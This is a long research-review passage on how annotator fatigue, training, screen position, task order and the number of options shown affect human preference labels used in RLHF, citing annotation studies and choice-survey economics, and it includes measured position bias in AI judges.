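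Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed labels from 908 Americans who each judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The researchers had randomly sorted 3,000 tweets into batches. From the first tweet to the fiftieth, the share labelled as hate speech fell by about 2.8 percentage points and the share labelled as offensive by about 4.5 points.

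Beck and colleagues think fatigue or boredom may be the main cause. They tested five versions of the form and found no pattern that would suggest a more specific explanation. Some annotators clicked through 100 screens and others only 50, but there was no clear difference between the two groups, so the number of tweets seems to matter more than the number of screens.

Noise alone cannot easily explain the result. Annotators labelled about 30% of the tweets as hate speech, so random answers should have pushed that share towards 50%, but it fell. This suggests that annotators either slipped into answering "no" because it was easy or became harder to shock after reading dozens of unpleasant tweets. It is also unclear whether the later labels were worse, because there was no independent set of correct answers. The decline could mean that people had learned to reserve "hate speech" for serious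 cases.

The design cannot settle this because each tweet appeared at the same position in its batch for everyone who saw it, so the early and late labels are always for different tweets.

The fixed order also makes the trend less certain than the published standard errors imply. Those errors are about as large as they would be if all 44,550 labels were independent. But roughly 15 people labelled each tweet, and they presumably tended to agree. If their labels had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the true standard errors would be about 2.3 times as large. The trend for offensive language would still be statistically significant, but the trend for hate speech would not.

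A shift like this might also distort pairwise feedback less. An annotator who has become harder to offend applies the new cutoff to both responses, so c cancels out of the difference between them. The comparison changes only if the annotator's priorities change, for example if they start to care less about offence and more about accuracy. This is an inference from the formula, and nobody seems to have tested it.

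Repeating items without telling the annotator avoids the problem of comparing different tweets. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, did this in a study of the phrase "rather than", which has become about seven times as common in papers on language technology since 2019. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase by whether each one annoyed them. They worked in two batches on different days, and in each batch, 40 early items reappeared later among new ones.

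One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats and the other to 67. Noise should change labels in both directions, while a shift in the annotator's standard should change them mostly in one. The first annotator changed three items to annoying and four from annoying to another label. The second changed two to annoying and none from it. These changes show little sign of drift within a batch, but there were so few that only a large drift would have been visible.

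The two annotators' standards did seem to change between days. The second annotator found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch, 10.0% in the second, and 5.0% in a later set, with no trend within either of the first two batches. The first annotator stayed at about 11.5% for two batches and then rose to 17.9%. That annotator reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, and both had seen an analysis of the first batch before they started the second. The hidden repeats could not detect these changes because each one appeared in the same batch as the original. Some items would have to be repeated on another day.

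The clearest fall in agreement comes from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), in which only three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. After a training round, they worked through seven batches between March and May. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

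The students' runs of identical labels also got longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, mainly because of two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were labelling automatically. This is weak evidence, because attentive people produce runs too. With the final dataset's mix of 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral tweets, labels in random order would form runs of about 1.6 on average. If a batch contained 5% positive, 40% negative and 55% neutral tweets, the average would be about 1.9 without any loss of attention.

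Timing may also explain the fall in agreement. Agreement was 98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, but 65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Students who repeatedly labelled the same tweets within a minute of each other were probably working in the same session and may have been discussing them, even though the software hid their labels from one another. In later batches, they spread their work over more days as tests and the end of the semester approached. Agreement may therefore have fallen partly because they stopped working together. The study cannot separate this effect from fatigue or diverging standards.

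The timing data cast doubt on speed as a warning sign. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine, but annotators sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was steady. Agreement fell most after speed had levelled off. The early speed-up looks more like practice than carelessness.

### Evidence that quality can hold

A much larger study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found almost no decline. It covered about nine million annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some workers described images, some wrote questions and answers about them, and others checked whether those answers were right. The table shows the results for workers who completed at least 100 tasks, which took five hours or more.

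| Job | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

For the checking job, accuracy means agreement with the majority of workers. The busiest 1% of image describers worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days. Describers got faster with experience, and their descriptions became slightly more repetitive.

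These results are good evidence that annotators don't inevitably get worse over weeks of repetitive work, but weaker evidence about a single long session. Hata and colleagues measured each person's progress from their first task to their last, however many days that took, so better work on a fresh morning could offset worse work on a tired evening. The workers could also stop whenever they liked, unlike employees with a daily quota, so anyone who felt their concentration going may have stopped before their accuracy fell.

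The work was also easier than comparing chatbot responses. A person checked 50 answers in about three minutes, or under four seconds each, whereas Du's annotators spent around 45 seconds reading and weighing each pair. Attention is probably easier to sustain when each judgment is so short.

### Training as deliberate learning

Survey respondents learn as a side effect of answering questions. A developer can also teach annotators how to choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in randomized experiments, reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a map, then compared pairs of short paths. In one example, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50.

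The researchers wanted to know what people meant when they preferred a path. They might add up the points earned on it, or they might judge how good the decisions were, meaning how far the path falls short of the best possible play. These two measures can rank paths differently. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction to collect a coin, and path B goes three moves towards the destination. A earns −2 points and B earns −3, so A is better on points. But B reflects better decisions, because the best possible final total is still 40 after B and only 35 after A.

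Either standard can serve as the measured value in the usual logit. A developer who assumes one while annotators use the other will misread their choices, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing the annotators instead of the equation. They tried three methods:

- They displayed each path's points, or its shortfall from the best play, next to the path.
- They taught people to calculate one of these quantities, with a worked example and practice with feedback. In a follow-up, people learned this in the delivery game but then judged paths in a different game, about a spaceship.
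- They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Method | Intended standard | People (treated / control) | Did choices move towards it? | Did it improve the learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Points | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display | Decisions | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
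| Training, same game | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, they got worse |
| Training, same game | Decisions | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Decisions | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Points | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Decisions | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The last column shows whether a program trained on the choices learned to play well more often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged this from graphs, without a statistical test.

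Showing people the quantities worked, but only as a proof of concept, because a developer who already knew each option's true value would not need annotators. Training is practical and had clear effects in the game used to train people. But the statistical tests treat each choice as a separate observation, which overstates the evidence from ten people. The experiment also changed the question when it introduced training, so its results don't separate the two effects.

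Training people to judge decisions did not carry over to the new game, perhaps because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect, learning a hard calculation and then a second game tired them out. Participants who had learned the easier standard, adding up points, said it was easier to focus and to follow the method. But the control group was already judging largely by decisions, which left less room for improvement, and nobody measured whether answers got worse during the session. If fatigue was the cause, training can produce some of the fatigue it is meant to offset.

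Rewording the question takes little effort, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with an element of chance, one question was designed to make people consider where a path would leave them. Instead, it made their choices depend significantly more on the quality of the decisions.

Participants in these experiments made pairwise comparisons, but not of chatbot responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the competing standards largely coincide when a language model gives a single response, so they expect their approach to be more useful for tasks that take many steps. A short course can probably change how people choose in other settings too, but the particular gains may not carry over.

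Comparisons between existing groups of annotators cannot replace such experiments. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports that trained in-house annotators and people hired from the general public gave consistent verdicts on 70% of 209 response pairs. The trained group agreed with GPT-4 on 64% of the pairs, and the outside group on 44%. The training may not explain this difference, because the in-house annotators were also highly educated. Higher agreement with GPT-4 also does not show that their verdicts were more accurate.

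### Revealing preferences or replacing them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that they changed how people express their preferences without changing the underlying rewards. Their experimental design nearly guaranteed this, because they told participants what each event was worth. Participants also had no strong personal views about coins that the training could change, whereas annotators do have views about tone, caution and politics. No one can look up annotators' true rewards to check whether training has changed them.

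Agreement with a taught standard is also poor evidence that training has uncovered a preference. The same kind of course moved one group towards counting points and another towards judging decisions, and at most one of those could have been the standard people already held. Teaching a standard differs from the process described by the discovered preference hypothesis, in which nobody tells people what to look for.

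*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person does, and fits with their related attitudes. Training can easily produce the first two without the others. An annotator who has learned to read "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent answers next week and under a new wording, even if they personally value emotional support instead. Behaviour outside the task is a better test. If trained annotators choose short responses at work but prefer long ones when they use a chatbot at home, the data reflect their training rather than their own preferences.

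This is a problem only if the developer wanted those preferences. In Coyne's terms, an annotator whose job is to extend the designers' judgement should set personal taste aside, so a course that teaches this has worked. If annotators are there to represent the public, the same course leads them to set aside the preferences the developer wants to collect. Developers who want both kinds of judgement could ask annotators which response follows the guidelines and which one they would rather receive, and store the answers separately.

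### Which remedies have been tested

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested practice with feedback in a controlled study, but only in combination with other interventions, and they measured whether people followed a standard, not whether they stayed alert. Other studies customarily include practice. Du gave every annotator a two-hour training session and 100 practice examples, so the study cannot show what effect either had. The Setswana students practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was high afterwards but later fell, and there was no untrained group to compare them with.

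There is even less evidence for calibration sessions, in which annotators discuss difficult cases to keep their standards aligned. All of Du's groups held them regularly, so there was no group without them for comparison. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators relabel a few training items at the start of each batch, and that they have a discussion or a rest after giving the same label too many times in a row, but neither recommendation has been tested by them. Relabelling should at least detect a change in an annotator's standards, since the items stay the same.

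*Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* reports an experiment on Mechanical Turk in which short diversions significantly improved worker retention in jobs lasting hours. This result doesn't show whether breaks improve accuracy. If data quality normally holds up because tired people leave, breaks that keep them working could help or hurt it, depending on how well the breaks restore their attention.

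None of these studies randomly assigned annotators to shorter or longer sessions, so any specific limit is a guess. Bradley and Daly's limit of about ten comparisons is a poor guide because later surveys did not support it and training makes annotators expensive to replace. At the speed of Du's binary group, 100 practice examples take an hour and a quarter, in addition to the two-hour training session. A developer who replaced each annotator after 50 comparisons would pay for about five hours of training per hour of labelling. It makes more sense to limit the length of each sitting and bring the same people back, although spreading the work over more days gives their standards more time to drift. Abdulmumin and colleagues propose that all annotators finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, but this is also untested.

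Choosing annotators carefully may improve accuracy more than managing their hours. Hata and colleagues found that a worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their work to within 3.4 percentage points on average. They also randomly assigned 1,134 workers to stricter or looser rules for accepting work. Stricter rules did not make individual workers more accurate, but the less accurate ones tended to leave.

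Selecting annotators is riskier when there is no correct answer. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points out of 100. If those annotators had only been noisy, removing them should have changed the averages much less. Their answers leaned in one direction, so a developer who filters them out as tired or careless also shifts the overall harm ratings.

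## Order effects: position on the screen and place in the sequence

Answers can be biased even when people are alert and careful. They may favour the option on the left, or the response they read last, whatever it contains (a position effect). An earlier question can also change the answer to a later one (a sequence effect). Designers can guard against both with little effort, but each needs its own measure. Swapping the sides of the options addresses position effects, and shuffling the tasks addresses sequence effects.

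### A constant for one side of the screen

Economists measure a position effect by estimating the bias term in the logit as a constant, c, for the left side of the screen. It replaces b in the earlier formula, with the left-hand option as A. When two options are equally good, c is the logarithm of the odds that someone picks the left one. If c is 0, people split evenly. If c is 0.10, 52.5% pick the left option, and if it is 0.5, 62% do. A negative c means that position favors the right option.

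Dividing c by an attribute's weight expresses the pull in that attribute's units. In the Kenyan clinic survey, a kilometre of travel had a weight of −0.082, so a constant of 0.10 would offset about 1.2 km. If two clinics were otherwise identical, the one on the left could be 1.2 km further away and members would still choose it half the time.

This reading of c only works if nothing else distinguishes the two sides. In the Sydney survey that Hess and colleagues re-analysed, the first option was always the driver's current trip, so a positive constant could reflect attachment to a familiar route as much as a habit of picking the first option. Their Danish survey is a cleaner test because it offered two unnamed trips that differed only in time and cost.

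### The left-hand option in Denmark

The Danish respondents favoured the option they read first, most strongly in their first task. Among the 1,725 non-commuters, the constant for the first task was so large that travel time had no statistically significant effect on the choice. The constant dropped quickly after that. It also declined among commuters, and the trend was statistically significant in both groups. Because the task order was random, the content of the tasks cannot explain the decline.

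Even so, the published fit of the first-task model implies that at most about 70% of non-commuters picked the left-hand trip. If the share had been higher, a prediction based on the share alone would have fit the choices better than the model did.

The model's scale multiplies the constant as well as the attributes, so the pull toward the left-hand trip also explains the sharp fall in the non-commuters' scale after the first task, from 1 to 0.35. When a large majority picks the left-hand trip, choices are easy to predict and the scale looks high, even though people are paying less attention to the trips. Hess and colleagues suggest that respondents may simplify the first task by taking the first option, and cite other work suggesting that the first choice is the hardest.

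Starting with a practice task and discarding the answer would remove much of an effect like this. The effect would also matter less for annotators, since the first task is one of eight in the Danish survey but perhaps one of several hundred in a labelling job. Other position effects may be more serious. *Beyond Randomization*, by Mao, Kessels and Mee, uses a survey about product packaging to show that ignoring the order of the options within each task can severely bias the estimates.

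### Position in comparisons of AI responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about 9,100 pairs of AI responses, built for the chip maker NVIDIA. Most of the pairs have verdicts from at least three annotators. The annotators first scored each response for helpfulness and other qualities. They then said which was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not call a tie.

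The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair. Response 2 was ahead in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. In the remaining pairs, the verdicts roughly cancelled out. With this many pairs, a gap of 5.1 percentage points is too large to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the response annotators read last may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the responses in second place. Helpfulness scores were also higher for Response 2 more often, in 39.3% of pairs compared with 33.9% for Response 1. These scores don't clearly support the second explanation, even though annotators scored each response separately, because they had both responses in front of them and position could have affected the scores too.

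Most of the gap comes from slight preferences, with 18.5% for Response 2 and 14.8% for Response 1. A weak bias towards one side of the screen would produce this pattern, because it would change only close decisions. A small difference in quality would produce it too. Randomly assigning responses to sides would have ruled out the quality explanation.

If position caused the whole gap, the responses were otherwise equally good, and there were no ties, the 5.1 points would correspond to a split of 52.55% to 47.45%. The constant favouring the second response would then be ln(52.55/47.45), or about 0.10. (Excluding the actual ties instead gives 0.13.) Such a constant has little effect on any one answer. If 73% of people would otherwise prefer a response, 75% prefer it when it is in the favoured position and 71% when it is not.

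Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) tested directly for a position effect in *PARIKSHA*. Workers for Karya, an Indian data company, compared pairs of responses from 30 models in ten Indian languages. They viewed each pair on a smartphone and chose A, B or a tie. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the sides flipped, and on average more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same. GPT-4, which judged the same pairs, was also more than 90% consistent.

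This rules out a strong position effect, but the test is bad at detecting a weak one. If two responses are equally good and the position constant is 0.10, each response wins 52.5% of the time on one side and 47.5% on the other. Two independent verdicts in opposite orders then agree 49.9% of the time, compared with 50% if position had no effect. The high consistency in PARIKSHA may mainly reflect easy pairs, because the models ranged from GPT-4o to older ones that placed near the bottom in every language.

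The overall split between A and B is more informative. Watts and colleagues had each model supply Response A and Response B equally often, so the totals would have shown if annotators favored one position. They saw no particular preference. In both datasets, then, any position bias among human annotators appears to be small.

Some AI judges, language models that compare responses in place of people, have a much stronger position bias. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) gave 27,734 pairs of responses to three models from late 2025 and randomised the order within each pair. All three models favoured the second response.

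| Judge | Chose the second response | Constant towards the second response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 53.1% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.1% | 0.08 |

The constants come from the same conversion as before. They are minimums, because position changes fewer verdicts when one response is clearly better. People's choices in this dataset split almost exactly 50–50 between the two sides, but Wedgwood and colleagues reassigned the sides after people had answered, so the even split is no evidence that position doesn't affect people.

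*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports a similar bias toward the second response. Its AI annotators agreed with people on 63.03% of pairs when the response people had preferred came first and on 69.30% when it came second, which implies a constant of about 0.14. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), however, the bias favored the first response. The largest model's choice depended on position for 18% of pairs, and in nearly all of those it chose the first. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias in AI judges is strongest when the responses are close in quality, as the logit with a constant would predict.

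### How an earlier task changes a later answer

In a survey about tap water, the price in one task can anchor answers to later ones. Someone who has just considered paying €50 a year for better water may accept a higher price afterwards than someone who started at €10. Contrast has the opposite effect, making an average scheme look poor immediately after an excellent one.

People may also answer strategically. If a survey offers an improvement for €10 a year and later offers the same improvement for €20, a respondent willing to pay €20 might refuse the later offer in the hope of getting the earlier price.

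Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012), in *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, found robust evidence of order effects in a large experiment on improvements to tap water. They separated the effect of a task's place in the sequence from the effect of what came before it, and examined changes in both preferences and the randomness of answers.

They also tested a remedy: telling some respondents in advance what tasks would come. People who know the full range of offers should have less reason to treat the first price as normal, but they can also see from the start which offers are bargains. Advance notice significantly changed the pattern of order effects in people's preferences but did not eliminate it.

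Day and Pinto Prades, in *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments*, likewise found that answers depend on the particular order of the tasks. Models that let answers change only with the task number, such as those economists use to detect fatigue, cannot capture this. People who have just seen a bargain may answer the tenth task differently from people who have just seen a bad deal, and a model with one scale for the tenth task averages over the two groups.

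Practice tasks don't fully solve the problem either. *Learning how to choose* warns that the price and other attribute levels in a practice task can become a starting point that influences later choices. Giving everyone the same practice task may therefore replace confusion with a shared bias. Varying its content between people should help, for the same reason that varying the order of the real tasks does.

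These effects are unlikely to carry over equally to annotators. People answer strategically only when there is a price and they have some hope that their answer will affect what they get. Neither is usually true for a paid annotator comparing two chatbot responses. Anchoring and contrast are more likely to carry over, because they require only a previous judgment.

### One label after another

*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) provides the clearest evidence of sequence effects in annotation. It tested whether a worker's answer depended on their previous one, after controlling for the correct answer. Workers judged whether one sentence followed from another in one job, and which of two events had happened first in a second job.

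In both jobs, giving one answer made workers less likely to give it again on the next item. The logit coefficients were −0.19 for the sentences and −0.51 for the events. For an item that would otherwise have a 50% chance of getting a particular label, these lower the chance to 45% and 38%, respectively. The results exclude workers who gave every item the same label. When the researchers included them, the effect was no longer statistically significant in either job, because these workers' repeated labels offset the others' tendency to switch.

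The pattern could come from contrast or from the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical outcomes is due to end. Someone who has just answered "true" several times may start to expect a "false". Mathur and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart, but they cite earlier evidence of the fallacy in decisions by asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

A third job produced the opposite result. Workers scored the accuracy of translations on a 100-point scale, and each score tended to be slightly closer to the previous one, as anchoring would predict. An extra point on one translation added about 0.03 points to the next score for reliable workers, and 0.19 points for workers whose scores had failed quality checks.

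The effect weakened as reliable workers went through their batch of 100 translations, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last. They may have been learning how to use the scale. The effect did not weaken in this way among workers who failed the checks.

These coefficients are small, but they may understate the effect. The researchers used the average score from at least 15 workers as a proxy for the correct answer. All of those workers saw the translations in the same order, so the average contained the same sequence effect and hid part of it.

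A simpler comparison gives a larger figure. Translations that followed a high-scoring one received scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12. This figure may be too high because the order was fixed, so the same translations always followed good ones, and some of them may actually have been slightly better.

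Ratings of the emotions in news headlines showed no clear order effect among reliable workers. Workers rated each headline on seven qualities, so six other questions separated one rating of anger from the next. Mathur and colleagues suggest that this gap may have limited the effect, but the dataset may also have been too small to reveal it.

The order of two questions about the same item can also affect the answers. In a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues, annotators called 46.6% of tweets hateful when the question about hate speech came first, but only 39.3% when it followed a question about offensive language. Annotators who have already marked a tweet as offensive may feel less need to call it hateful too.

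Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), who report those figures in *Annotation Sensitivity*, found a much smaller difference in their own experiment with 917 annotators. Annotators labelled 29.6% of tweets hateful when that question came first and 28.2% when it came second. The paper reports the difference as statistically significant, but by a rough calculation it is only about two standard errors, even if every label is treated as independent.

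Order mattered more when annotators answered one question for all their tweets before starting on the other. They labelled 59.0% of tweets offensive when the question about offensiveness came first and 54.4% when it came second. Fatigue may have contributed, as Kern and colleagues suggest, since annotators had been working longer by the second round.

Pairwise feedback can use the same kind of question order. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference scored the helpfulness of both responses before they chose between them, and the difference in scores correlated with the preference at 0.90. The scores and preferences may agree because they measure much the same thing, or because people don't like to contradict a score they have just given. Asking half the annotators to choose first would show how much scoring first influences the choice.

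Newer evidence on sequences of separate items is mostly anecdotal. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, interviewed an annotator who had rated how subjective each text was. The annotator suspected that after several subjective texts in a row, they had begun to look for signs of objectivity and had rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is one person's impression, but it clearly describes a contrast effect.

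No one seems to have measured whether one comparison of chatbot responses affects the next. The effect may be smaller than in ratings, because an excellent pair that raises an annotator's expectations would lower their opinion of both responses in the next pair, and most of the change would cancel out. Other influences would not cancel. An annotator who has just caught a factual error may check facts more carefully in the next pair, which would count against whichever response contains a mistake. Someone who has picked the left-hand response four times in a row may feel that the right-hand one is due.

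### Remedies for position effects

Assigning responses to sides at random prevents either response from gaining an advantage from its side on average. In the earlier example, B is better than A by 0.3 units and a bias adds 0.5 units towards A. If the bias arises because A is on the left, moving A to the right shifts those 0.5 units to B.

| Position of A | Share choosing A |
|---|---|
| Always on the left | 55% |
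| Always on the right | 31% |
| On the left half the time | 43% |
| No position effect | 43% |

When sides are assigned at random, the overall result is almost exactly what it would be without a position effect. But position still affects each comparison, where A's chance of winning is either 55% or 31% depending on the side it was assigned.

Because of this leftover noise, the analyst would need about 13% more answers, by the Fisher information measure, to get the same precision as with no pull. For a constant of 0.10, the size of the gap in HelpSteer2-Preference, the increase is only about half a percent. If the real pull among annotators is that small, randomizing the sides solves nearly all of the problem.

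The software should randomize which response appears on the left separately for each annotator. Suppose three people see two equally good responses in the same positions, and the constant for the left-hand position is 0.5. Each person picks the left-hand response with probability 62%, but the majority picks it with probability 68%. Voting makes the bias worse because all three people lean the same way. If the positions are randomized separately for each person, the majority is equally likely to pick either response.

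Balancing goes further than randomizing by showing each model on each side equally often, as Watts and colleagues did. In 100 comparisons with random sides, a model might appear on the left 60 times. At a constant of 0.5, those ten extra appearances would raise its share of wins by about 2.4 percentage points against an equal opponent. Balancing prevents this without requiring more comparisons, but the benefit is small beside the margin of error, about ten points for 100 comparisons.

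Showing the same pair in both orders requires an extra judgment per pair, but it gives each response the same positional advantage. This is useful when individual pairs matter, as in a small test set. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) showed people 15 pairs per instruction in both orders and calculated the proportion of biased answers for each annotator. Such a proportion can mislead without a baseline, because someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time will choose the same side twice in 32% of pairs even without a position effect. A bias toward the left shows up only as more left-left answers than right-right ones.

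A developer can also swap the responses after people have judged them. Wang and colleagues trained a model that reads both responses together and writes a comparison, and they added a copy of each training example with the responses reversed and the verdict adjusted to match. The model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 86.8 without the swapped copies. Swapping adds training examples as well as balancing their order, so the gain may not come entirely from reduced position bias.

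Training a model on each comparison in both orders can keep it from learning to favour the second position, but doesn't correct the human verdicts. If an annotator preferred a response only because it came second, the training data will record that response as the winner in both positions. Most reward models score each response separately, without information about its position, so position bias can affect them only through the verdicts.

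The remaining option is to estimate c and subtract it, as Hess and colleagues did for the Danish survey. In the example above, fitting a constant would cut the number of extra answers from 13% to about 7%. This works best with random or balanced sides, because if stronger models usually fill the second slot, the constant may absorb some of their real advantage, and subtracting it would penalise better responses. One constant may also be too simple, since the pull can differ between people and, as in Denmark, change after the first task. None of the studies of human feedback described here tested a fitted constant.

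### Remedies for sequence effects

Dealing with sequence effects requires a separate random order for each annotator. A common shortcut is to shuffle the items once, divide them into batches, and give every annotator of a batch the same order. The study by Mathur and colleagues used this shortcut for all its translation workers.

Suppose two responses are equally good, but the preceding pair pushes annotators 0.2 units towards one of them, perhaps because it alerted them to a particular kind of mistake. If everyone sees the same order, 55% will prefer that response. With 1,500 annotators, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the analyst will confidently report a difference that doesn't exist. If each annotator has a separate order, the preceding pair will vary. If it pushes half of them 0.2 units one way and half the other, the split returns to 50–50.

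A shared order does less harm to averages over many items. If the order is random, each translation system's outputs will follow good and bad translations about equally often, so Mathur and colleagues expect little effect on the ranking of systems. A reward model trained on thousands of pairs should benefit from the same averaging. But the errors remain in the judgments of individual pairs. Adding annotators who see the same order cannot remove these errors, though collecting more pairs can dilute them.

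Mathur and colleagues recommend separate orders but did not test them against a shared one. In a simple trial, two groups of annotators could judge the same pairs, one in a shared shuffled order and the other with a separate order for each annotator. Researchers could then check whether the verdicts on particular pairs differed between the groups by more than chance. They would also know which pairs came before each verdict in the separate orders, so they could use the same data to produce the missing estimate of a sequence effect in pairwise feedback.

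## How many options to show, and whether to allow "no preference"

Software can easily randomise positions and task order, but deciding how many options to show is harder. Each extra option gives the analyst more information, since someone who picks the best of four responses has in effect preferred it to three others, but it also gives people more to read. Someone who has half forgotten the first response by the time they finish the fourth will choose less consistently, and this drop in scale may lose more information than the extra options add.

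Designers also have to decide whether people must choose an option. Some surveys include an opt-out, such as "neither" or "keep things as they are", and some feedback forms let annotators mark a tie.

### What a larger set is worth

Fisher information, which earlier put a price on noisy answers, can also compare sets of different sizes. Suppose the options are nearly equal in value and their features vary at random. Picking the best of J options then yields information proportional to

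s² (J − 1) / J

Going from two options to four raises the fraction from 0.50 to 0.75, so each choice provides 50% more information. A fall in scale from 1 to 0.82 would cancel the gain.

That comparison makes the larger set look better than it is, because four responses take about twice as long to read as two, and the annotator could have spent that time on two separate pairs. The table shows what different uses of four responses are worth, in units of one separate pairwise comparison. It assumes that people rank responses by picking the best, then the best of those left, and so on.

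| What the annotator does with four responses | Worth, in separate comparisons | Scale at which it only matches two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judges two separate pairs | 2.0 | – |
| Picks the best | 1.5 | Worse even at full scale |
| Picks the best and the worst | 2.8 | 0.84 |
| Ranks all four | 3.8 | 0.72 |

Picking only the best of four wastes reading time. Larger sets pay off when people make several judgements about the same responses, and only if their consistency holds up. (The table ignores the time it takes to read the prompt, which favours larger sets, since four responses can share one prompt.)

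### Entropy as a measure of complexity

To find out whether harder tasks lower the scale, economists need a measure of how hard a task is. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, borrowed one from information theory, called entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability that people choose a given option, and the sum runs over all the options in the task. Entropy is high when the choice is hard to predict. Two equally good options have an entropy of 0.69, and four equally good ones have an entropy of 1.39. If 90% of people choose the same option from a pair, entropy is only 0.33. If 90% choose the same option from a set of four and the rest split equally among the other three, it is 0.43, so by this measure a large set with an obvious winner is simpler than a close pair.

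Swait and Adamowicz then let the scale depend on entropy:

s = exp(θ₁H + θ₂H²)

If both coefficients are zero, every task has a scale of 1. If θ₁ is negative and θ₂ is positive, the scale first falls and then rises as entropy increases. The probabilities come from the same weights the model is estimating, so the analyst doesn't have to ask anyone how difficult a task felt.

They expected answers to be noisiest at intermediate entropy. When entropy is low, one option is clearly best and easy to pick, and when it is high, the options are nearly identical, so people should value them nearly equally. They tested this on ten datasets. Four recorded real choices, such as purchases of yogurt and ways of getting to work in São Paulo, and six came from surveys about things like orange juice, flats and places to hunt moose. Entropy had a significant effect on noise in eight of the ten. In four of those,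 noise peaked at intermediate entropy, as expected. In the other four, it fell steadily as entropy rose.

In the orange juice survey, for instance, people chose between four options in each of 16 tasks. The published coefficients imply a scale of 1 at zero entropy, 0.42 at an entropy of 0.54, and 1.8 at an entropy of 1.25, so the hardest choices had the highest scale. People may still have found it hard to tell the options apart in those tasks, because the scale multiplies the difference in value between options, and that difference was small.

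The results give little guidance on how many options to show, because each of the six surveys used the same number of options throughout. Entropy varied only because some options were closer in value than others. Entropy is also a problematic measure for pairs, since with two options it depends only on the difference in value between them. Letting the scale vary with entropy then only changes the shape of the logistic curve, so an analyst cannot tell a real effect of difficulty from a curve that had the wrong shape to begin with.

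The pattern is not stable either. In *The Effect of Choice Environment and Task Demands on Consumer Behavior* (1996), Swait and Adamowicz used entropy in six case studies and found nearly random choices both when tasks were very easy and when they were very hard. This is roughly the reverse of the hump they found three years later.

Entropy may be a poor guide to what people find difficult. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* reports a survey in which respondents rated the difficulty of each choice, and the usual measures of complexity did not fully explain their ratings. Contu points out in a doctoral thesis that the many studies of complexity and noise don't share a definition of complexity.

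### Surveys that varied the number of options

Economists often judge a task format by how consistently people answer, as DeShazo and Fermo (2002) did in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, used the same criterion to study the number of options. They varied the number of tasks and the number of options per task across versions of a survey, and estimated how the scale parameter, which measures consistency, changed with both. The best combination was six tasks with five options each.

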